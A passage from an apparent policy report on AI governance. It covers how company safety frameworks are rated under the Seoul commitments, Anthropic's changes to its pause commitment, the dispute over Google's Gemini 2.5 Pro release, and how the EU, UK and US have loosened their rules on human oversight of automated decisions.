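A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. The median overall score was 18%. A framework that combined the best score on each criterion would have reached 51%, so companies could raise their scores a good deal just by copying the best parts of one another's frameworks.

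The Future of Life Institute instead had seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and give each company a letter grade for each area they reviewed. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

| Company | Overall framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Grade for safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
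| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not covered |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not covered |
| Amazon | 18% | Not covered |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not covered |
| Magic | 11% | Not covered |
| Naver | 10% | Not covered |
| Cohere | 8% | Not covered |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- |
| Mistral AI | No framework | F |

Both assessments have weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. As Axios points out, the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Neither group could check whether companies do what they have written, so a company that made elaborate promises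 and ignored them would outscore one with careful staff and a short framework.

The Seoul commitments are less demanding than SaferAI's criteria, so the low totals alone do not show that any company broke them. But the signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, so outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken a promise to keep the risk of a cyberattack "acceptable".

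The frameworks are also weak on the risk that people lose control of an AI system, the risk most directly relevant to human override. The median score for measures against it was 6%. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described research they intended to do. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" but did not identify them or say when they might be ready.

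Few companies give anyone independent the power to overrule executives who want to release a model. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the decisions and can accept any remaining risk. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse those decisions. Most other companies' frameworks do not describe a similar board committee.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

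Several companies' frameworks allow an exception to the promise to stop if rivals are less careful, although paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which contains the promise, includes no such exception.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it lowered them, it would also publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's third framework, from September 2025, lets the company weigh how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. According to a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors'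 behaviour. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. Suppose a rival has already released a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Withholding a second model with the same ability would cost its developer money and might protect few people, because an attacker could use the first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

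However, each company then measures its own safety against its competitors'. If one developer relaxes its safeguards, a second can relax its own and cite the first, and a third can cite both. Governments used similar reasoning to delay the Basel rules, but the AI companies have written it into their frameworks in advance. A second model can also add to the danger even if the first is still available, for example if it is cheaper or easier to use.

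Google DeepMind made other changes at the same time. Its previous framework set one threshold at AI that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new framework referred only to "historical rates", without a number or dates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders could no longer tell who was responsible for approving a decision. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for these changes, although the Seoul commitments call for reasons. They add that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public documents, but readers cannot tell whether it has done so without an explanation.

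xAI's changes are harder to defend. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber capabilities, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI also released the model without a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities and test results, despite having promised to share its evaluations. The final version weakened a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards, and it said that xAI "may" notify the police of an emergency where the draft had promised to do so immediately. Since the first version was only a draft, xAI could argue that it never broke a finished policy. But nobody can use a threshold to stop a model if the company deletes the threshold after the model has passed it.

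### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's retreat from a promise to stop is the best documented. Its original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained a commitment to pause unilaterally.

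Anthropic gave three reasons:

1. *Unclear evidence.* Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
2. *Politics.* Governments had moved slowly on safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
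3. *Feasibility.* The strongest safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". One example was protection against theft by the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic wrote that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. An executive bluntly cited competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

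This is the reasoning Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, applied to a company. Anthropic thought its safeguards were worth having, but gave up a promise to maintain them partly because rivals had not made the same sacrifice. It had hoped its original policy would start a "race to the top" in which other developers copied its precautions. They did to some extent, but copying the easier safeguards did not solve the problem of the more burdensome ones.

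Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances. The public could learn more from these measures than from the old policy, but they do not oblige the company to stop.

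People disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, includes an acknowledgement that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One participant replied that the company's employees had described the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

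Whether Anthropic also broke the Seoul commitments depends on a clause in their preamble, under which the companies' approaches "may evolve". The clause applies to paragraphs I to VIII, which include the promise to stop. In AGORA's copy of the text, the only condition is that the company is open about the change and gives its reasons. Anthropic did both at length, and it publishes marked-up versions that show what it altered in each revision. On this reading, it followed the procedure but gave up the promise. A critic could reply that a company may change how it meets a commitment but not whether it meets it, and nobody has the authority to settle the question.

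The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But none of them offered to pause first. They wanted several companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

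### What happened when a threshold was reached

Later in 2026 Anthropic reached one of its own thresholds. It had revised its policy four times between February and July, according to its version history. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records changes to two thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and another for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons.

On 10 November the company told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A day earlier, the company had stated in its newest model's documentation, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because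 the first concerned the company's expected progress and the second a single model. They also show how much judgement a company exercises in deciding whether it has met its own threshold.

By the end of the month, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), had announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he argued for slowing down but called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

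The pause is evidence that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a product without waiting for its rivals. It covers less than the Seoul promise, which applies to development as well as deployment. A company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them internally. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also decide when to end it. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as a demonstration of principles he wants in American law, which suggests he does not think voluntary restraint is enough.

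### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published a short card about three weeks later and a more detailed one at the end of April, after members of the public had been using the model for a month.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. They argued that Google had set a dangerous precedent by releasing an AI model without details of its safety tests, and asked the company to clarify how it would keep its promises.

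Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks and outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined it. But Google also said it gave the institute access only after releasing the model.

The wording of the commitments supports both sides. Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to report its capabilities and limitations publicly, and to be open about how they implement the commitments. The parliamentarians could say that a report published weeks after release is little use to people deciding whether to rely on the model. Google could answer that the text sets no deadline for reporting. The text also commits companies to considering outside tests only "as appropriate", and does not require the British institute to run one before release.

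No body exists to rule on whether three weeks was too long, so the dispute ended with an accusation and a denial. Every other signatory would have learned from a ruling what to expect. Google eventually published the information in a detailed card, but it did so four months before the letter, so the letter cannot have been the cause. A month after the letter, Google DeepMind published a framework that was vaguer in several respects than the one it replaced.

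The letter did show that politicians could use the Seoul commitments to criticise a company by name. Without the commitments, the parliamentarians could have called the release irresponsible, but they could not have accused Google of breaking its word. But Google lost no licence or contract over the letter, and the parliamentarians had no power to penalise it.

### What have the host governments done?

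The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments together. The UK government last updated its page on the commitments three days before the Paris summit, and the page does not show which companies later published a framework. The AI Security Institute analysed what the frameworks have in common but did not score them.

South Korea does not appear to have published its own assessment. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), uses a tracker run by civil society in its description of the deadline. Neither host has publicly named a company that missed the deadline, although compiling a list would take little more than searching 20 websites.

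The hosts may have been reluctant to criticise companies that had volunteered, since a company that expects public criticism may not sign the next text. The commitments also gave the hosts a limited role. They give each company's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters, a say in the thresholds and access to some information too sensitive to publish. South Korea is the home government of Naver and Samsung. The UK is the home government of none of the 20 signatories, because Google DeepMind is based in London but the signatory was its parent company, which is based in California.

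## Did the texts restrain the European Union or the United Kingdom?

Both the EU and the UK have loosened binding rules on human oversight since 2025. The EU postponed the AI Act's oversight requirements for high-risk systems by at least a year and is negotiating a change to its rule on fully automated decisions. The UK, which had kept that rule after leaving the EU, replaced it with a more permissive one.

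The EU and the UK also retreated from parts of their original plans, which could count as restraint if one of the four texts helped cause the retreat. Endorsement is easy to establish, since both are Adherents to the OECD Principles and both joined the G7 statement that welcomed the Hiroshima Code. The UK and all 27 EU countries belong to UNESCO, although the EU itself does not. It is harder to establish whether the texts covered these changes and whether they affected the outcome.

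### Two European rules on human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk systems. These include software for hiring, credit scoring, police work and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
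- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- bring the system to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd, two people generally have to confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

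Article 14 of the EU AI Act is much more exact than the OECD's "capacity for human agency and oversight". An inspector can check whether a hiring tool lets a recruiter reverse its rankings, and a provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But the article doesn't require a recruiter to look at every application, and it doesn't give rejected applicants a right to speak to a recruiter.

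Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to that. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

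Courts have interpreted Article 22 strictly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. The court added that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. That year a Dutch appeal court ruled that Uber's deactivation of some drivers' accounts counted as automated decision-making because the staff involved had played little more than a symbolic part.

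### Sixteen more months without Article 14

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many digital laws. It consists of two proposals, one on the AI Act and one on data and privacy. The AI proposal became law within eight months.

The Commission wanted to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems until companies had technical standards or guidance to follow. It did not propose to rewrite Article 14. According to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that this material was available, with a final deadline in case it never was. Parliament insisted on fixed dates instead, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026).

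| High-risk systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or guidance are available, and no later than 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that safety law already covers | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards or guidance are available, and no later than 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |

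Parliament's fixed dates are the same as the Commission's final deadlines, which limits the protection they add. They remove the Commission's discretion over timing, so companies and the people they assess know when the rules begin, but they also remove the chance that the rules would apply sooner.

The institutions moved quickly because the original deadline was close. The Council of the EU, where the 27 national governments vote, reached its position on 13 March 2026. Negotiators struck an informal deal on 6 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The new regulation entered into force on 27 July, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

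Delaying Article 14 loosened it, even though nobody had yet had to comply, because the EU had already enacted the rule and set a date for it. Some effects will last beyond 2027, because the high-risk requirements generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore start selling hiring software in November 2027 and not have to meet Article 14 for as long as it kept the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design doesn't change.

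Other parts of the regulation strengthened public control. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission's AI Office became the sole supervisor of systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and it can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, according to Rijo. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the main changes as adjustments to deadlines and supervisors' powers that leave the AI Act's risk-based approach in place.

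The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that fall into a high-risk category but that the providers themselves judge harmless. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that this would remove public accountability, since outsiders could no longer see which companies had exempted themselves. The Council restored the duty to register in its March position.

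### The rule on automated decisions

The data proposal has moved much more slowly, and its treatment of Article 22 has changed several times.

The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make such decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, called this a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to "a permission with conditions". The three conditions would have been the same as the existing exceptions, and people would have kept their right to human intervention after a decision.

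The Commission also wanted to widen the exception for contracts. The exception currently applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. On a strict reading, an online lender that could employ staff to assess applications doesn't meet that test. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, another law firm's summary, explains that under the proposal a decision could count as necessary even if a human could have taken it. The lender could then automate every refusal, even if it had plenty of staff.

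In February 2026 the Cypriot presidency of the Council circulated a first compromise that left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this as one of several significant improvements. In April the presidency reintroduced an amendment in a different form. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), states that the new version "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and keeps the three exceptions as they are in the GDPR.

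However, the wider reading of "necessary" survived in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain how to interpret a law. Under recital 38 of a leaked June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the fact that a human could take the decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". A controller is the organisation that decides how to use the data. If several automated methods work equally well, the controller should choose the least intrusive, but the recital does not require it to consider using a person instead.

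The Council kept the prohibition but gave the Commission much of what it wanted in practice. A recital cannot override an article, and a court might still interpret "necessary" narrowly. But judges often rely on recitals when an article is unclear, so the lender would have a good argument that it no longer needs to justify replacing its staff.

Supporters of reform were also unhappy with the Council. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on a law and economics blog, complained that the Council was cutting back the changes to the law itself, expanding the recitals, and giving more power to regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary.

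The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and the two institutions will then negotiate a final text. Members of Parliament vary widely in their views. *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 of their amendments on data protection and online privacy. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 continues to apply in its original form.

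### What persuaded the Council to retreat?

In its April note, the presidency gives reasons for each change. It attributes the retreat on Article 22 to demands from "several delegations", meaning national governments. It also says it considered a joint opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. It does not say whether that opinion affected Article 22.

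The authorities' influence is clearer on another part of the package. The Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, which would have reduced the information the GDPR protects. The Council abandoned the idea after the authorities' negative opinion, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also credits civil society groups and academics for the Council's retreat, though EDRi, as a campaigning network, has an interest in showing that campaigns work.

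Neither the note nor recital 38 mentions the OECD Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation, the Hiroshima Code or the Seoul commitments. A government may have cited one of them in private comments to the presidency, and nobody outside the negotiations would know. But the presidency named other outside sources that shaped its wording, including the joint opinion, new guidelines on scientific research and two judgments of the Court of Justice. If UNESCO's provisions on human review had been an important argument for keeping the prohibition, the presidency would have had good reason to cite them too.

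The European Commission did not rely on the four texts to make the opposite case, either. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) opens by citing two reports on Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, and repeated calls from EU leaders for simpler rules. Its main theme is competitiveness. The Commission could have quoted the OECD's advice on adapting regulation to encourage innovation, but it had stronger political support within the EU.

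### How the UK reversed the rule

The UK copied the GDPR, including Article 22, into its own law when it left the EU. In 2021 a government task force on regulatory reform recommended deleting the article, and the government consulted on the idea.

Most respondents who addressed the question opposed deletion, and many described the right to human review as a key safeguard. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warned that removing it was not in people's interests and would probably reduce trust in AI. In June 2022 the government dropped the idea and decided instead to change Article 22 from a general prohibition into a right to specific safeguards.

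The Conservative government's bill to do this ran out of time before the 2024 election. Labour then included similar provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025. Section 80 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The main provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

An organisation can now let software take a significant decision on almost any legal basis for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It no longer has to show that one of the three exceptions applies. In return, it must:

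1. give the person information about the decision;
2. let her make representations about it;
3. let her obtain human intervention;
4. let her contest the decision.

People therefore still have a right to human intervention, but they must ask for it. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. To use such data for a fully automated decision, an organisation needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that requires or authorises the decision.

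Suppose the welfare agency that stopped checking housing benefit refusals were in Britain. Before February 2026, it would normally have needed a law authorising fully automated refusals. It can now rely on its general public task, as long as a tenant can have a member of staff review her refusal. If it uses information about her disability to reach the decision, it still needs a specific legal basis or her explicit consent.

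The police have a further exemption that lets them withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The person affected may never learn about the automated decision, but this review does not depend on a complaint.

The Act also defines a decision as fully automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". This could include refusals that an official approves by the hundred without reading them, which UNESCO's requirement for humans to take final medical decisions does not clearly cover. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful. They could use that power to rule out rubber-stamping, or to accept a level of involvement that critics would consider a formality.

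### Did any of the texts help to save human review in Britain?

The UK's 2022 retreat from a proposal to remove a right to human review is the more likely example of restraint. Only months earlier, the government had endorsed UNESCO's paragraph 38, which calls for a staff member who can "review and correct the decision". That paragraph covered at least part of the proposal, because deleting Article 22 without a replacement would have made the paragraph much harder to honour.

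There is no evidence that the texts influenced the UK government. It attributed its change of mind to the consultation, in which respondents defended human review as a protection in its own right. The ICO made a similar argument about people's interests and public trust. Both arguments would have carried the same weight without UNESCO's Recommendation or any other international commitment.

The later debates in Parliament led to only modest changes. Members of the House of Lords pressed for stronger protection against automated decisions, and ministers promised to require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The longest fight over the bill was about whether AI companies should have to disclose their use of copyrighted work. Beeban Kidron, who later signed the letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, led the campaign for disclosure.

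A passing reference to the OECD or UNESCO during four years of consultation and debate would not change this assessment, because the known changes have other explanations.

### Is a right to complain enough?

The governments deny that they have weakened protection. The Commission describes its amendments as "technical in their nature" and designed to preserve the same standard of fundamental rights. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for data protection, told a privacy conference in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (quoted in Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Helen McEntee, an Irish minister, said the Council's position maintained "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (quoted in The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

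The argument behind these statements is serious. Companies complained that they could not tell when Article 22 allowed automation, and some may have added a nominal human check as a precaution. Such a check costs money and protects nobody if the employee always agrees with the software. It may be better to let the software decide the easy cases and have trained staff examine the disputed ones. The UK government also estimated that the Act as a whole would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years, though most of its provisions do not concern automated decisions.

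The Commission could argue that enforcing Article 14 of the AI Act before the standards were ready would have confused companies without producing oversight. A small company can't easily prove that its system allows "effective" oversight if nobody has agreed how to measure it. Some companies might have delayed useful products or spent money on controls that the eventual standards made obsolete.

Critics mainly answer that a right to complain protects fewer people than a prohibition. A rejected applicant has to realise software made the decision, suspect it was wrong, and have the time and confidence to challenge it. The people most likely to need housing benefit are often the least able to do that. Under a prohibition, a regulator can act against the organisation even if no applicant complains. British civil liberties groups, including the Open Rights Group, argued that the 2025 Act shifts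 the burden onto individuals in this way.

Critics of the EU package also doubt that the Commission knew what effects the package would have. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposals, is about 150 pages long, but its analysis of the measures covers automated decisions in only about a page. According to Rudl, Germany had wanted an assessment before the Council voted, though the dispute he describes was mainly about cookie banners.

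The omnibus could also make it harder for people to challenge decisions, even if Article 22 stayed the same. Workers have used the GDPR's right of access to find out what data a company holds about them and how it manages them. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse or charge for requests they consider abusive. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The article notes that Uber drivers had relied on access requests to defend their rights. A driver who can't get her data may not discover that an algorithm dismissed her, and her right to human intervention would then be of little use.

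The Council's June draft gives examples of abuse, such as requesting data only to provoke a refusal and then demand compensation. That example would not apply to a driver who wants to know why she lost her account. But the draft also describes "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive, and a driver who does not know what data the company holds may find it hard to make a narrow request.

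On balance, the critics have the better argument about Article 22. The governments are right that human intervention remains available, but fewer people will probably benefit from it if each of them has to ask. The case for delaying Article 14 is stronger, because the standards were late. But that does not justify exempting systems sold during the delay for as long as their design stays the same.

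### Would the texts have ruled out the changes?

Even a government that took the four texts very seriously could have made most of these changes.

None of the texts sets a date by which governments must require human oversight, so the EU did not contradict them by postponing Article 14. The EU can say it is still doing its best to apply the OECD Principles, only later. The postponement comes closest to conflicting with UNESCO's strictest provision, on medical diagnosis and treatment, because Article 14 will now apply a year later to many AI systems in medical devices. But UNESCO wants states to ensure that humans make the final decisions, and European doctors remain responsible for those decisions under other laws.

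The new rules on automated decisions also fit the texts reasonably well. Under the UK's Article 22C, a person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision, which is roughly what UNESCO's paragraph 38 calls for. The OECD's wording is even looser than UNESCO's. The Commission's original proposal would have kept the same right as the UK's.

The main difficulty is UNESCO's paragraph 26, under which humans should make the final decision when its impact is irreversible or difficult to reverse. The UK's Act contains no such general rule, so if an automated refusal of housing benefit led to an eviction, a critic could say the UK had fallen short of the standard it endorsed. The government would reply that the tenant could have asked for a review before losing her home.

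European law was stricter than the texts before the changes, and in most respects it still is. Both governments loosened their rules without clearly dropping to the minimum they had endorsed, so the texts had little chance to restrain them.

### What did limit the changes

| Proposed change | What happened to it | Main influence on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU: start date for high-risk rules that depends on standards | Replaced with fixed dates | European Parliament |
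| EU: narrower definition of personal data | Dropped by the Council | Data protection authorities |
| EU: Article 22 as a permission with conditions | Prohibition kept in the Council's drafts, but with a wider reading of "necessary" | National governments, possibly helped by data protection authorities |
| UK: deletion of Article 22 | Withdrawn in favour of a permission with safeguards | Consultation responses and the ICO |

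Parliament, the national governments and the data protection authorities all had leverage that the four texts lack. The first two can block an EU law. The data protection authorities cannot, but they enforce the GDPR, so legislators have to expect them to interpret any new wording in light of their objections. The authorities also gave an opinion on this proposal, whereas the OECD and UNESCO have no regular procedure for commenting on draft laws.

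Court rulings affected the negotiations before anyone had challenged the new rules. The SCHUFA judgment had established that Article 22 was a prohibition, so the Commission's proposal looked like a change of principle rather than a clarification. But when the Commission tried to loosen the rules by narrowing the definition of personal data, it drew on another ruling. In September 2025, the Court of Justice had held that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for everyone who handles it.

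The EU's rules on data transfers also constrained the UK. Companies can send personal data from the EU to Britain without special contracts only while the Commission considers British protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. In 2020 the New Economics Foundation and University College London estimated that losing this status, known as data adequacy, would cost British firms £1 billion to £1.6 billion. Ministers repeatedly assured Parliament that they had designed their reforms to keep data adequacy.

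Adequacy works somewhat like a FATF listing, because the prospect of losing it gives businesses a reason to lobby against bold reform. In an October 2025 opinion, the European Data Protection Board drew attention to the UK's new ministerial powers, including those over automated decisions. That December, the Commission renewed the UK's status until the end of 2031. The main changes to British data protection law took effect about seven weeks later.

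The threat did not stop the UK from reversing Article 22, and it is hard to prove that the threat saved the right to human intervention. It probably discouraged the government from going further, because a country with no human review would have had much more trouble showing that its protection was equivalent.

That constraint also depends on EU law staying as strict as it is now. The Commission compares British rules with the EU's own, so if the final Digital Omnibus makes automated decisions easier in the EU, the UK could relax its safeguards further without putting its data flows at risk.

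## Did the texts restrain the United States?

Since 2025 the federal government and at least two American states have loosened rules on human oversight. The White House budget office dropped some safeguards for AI in federal agencies. Colorado repealed its AI Act before companies had to comply with it, and Utah waived parts of its medical licensing law so that AI can prescribe drugs. The United States had already endorsed the OECD Principles and the Hiroshima Code, but it has never endorsed the UNESCO Recommendation, which has the strictest wording on doctors.

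### What the United States endorsed and what it left

The first Trump administration signed the OECD Principles in May 2019, and the United States still adheres to them, as all OECD members do. President Biden joined the other G7 leaders in welcoming the Hiroshima Code on 30 October 2023. Their statement puts governments under no continuing duty that a later president would need to renounce.

The United States was only an observer at UNESCO's 2021 negotiations on AI, as the agency's rapporteur recorded. It rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, but rejoining states do not have to endorse earlier recommendations. It will leave again on 31 December 2026.

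None of the reasons the United States gave for leaving UNESCO concerned AI. A White House spokeswoman accused the agency of supporting "woke, divisive cultural and social causes", according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The State Department objected to UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals and to what it called anti-Israel rhetoric. It also objected to UNESCO's 2011 admission of Palestine, which administrations of both parties had opposed, according to Cottiero and Haggard's *Here We Go Again* (2025). Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said the reasons were the same as seven years earlier, when UNESCO had not yet adopted its AI Recommendation.

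The United States also refused to sign a newer text, a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, supported it. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The UK refused to sign as well, but its government objected that the statement did too little on global governance and national security.

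### Two memoranda on AI in government

On the day the G7 leaders welcomed the Hiroshima Code, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation reduced the government's ability to understand advanced systems, but it did not contradict the Hiroshima Code, because the Code addresses companies.

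Biden's order had also led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies operate, to issue rules for the government's own use of AI. Its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave agencies until December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it.

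OMB's new director replaced that memorandum on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", but keeps a list of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Agencies had a year to adopt them.

| Safeguard | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of decisions | Agencies must identify decisions that AI may not take without additional human oversight | Agencies must ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
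| Human review of the system | At least once a year, and after significant changes | Periodically, where feasible |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Agencies must tell people when their use of AI leads to one | No such requirement |
| Appeal | Timely human consideration, where practicable | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Choice of a human instead of AI | Yes, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
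| Pilot programmes | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer |

In 2024 OMB required agencies to offer notice, appeal and the option of dealing with a human instead only for AI that affects people's rights. Both memoranda let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

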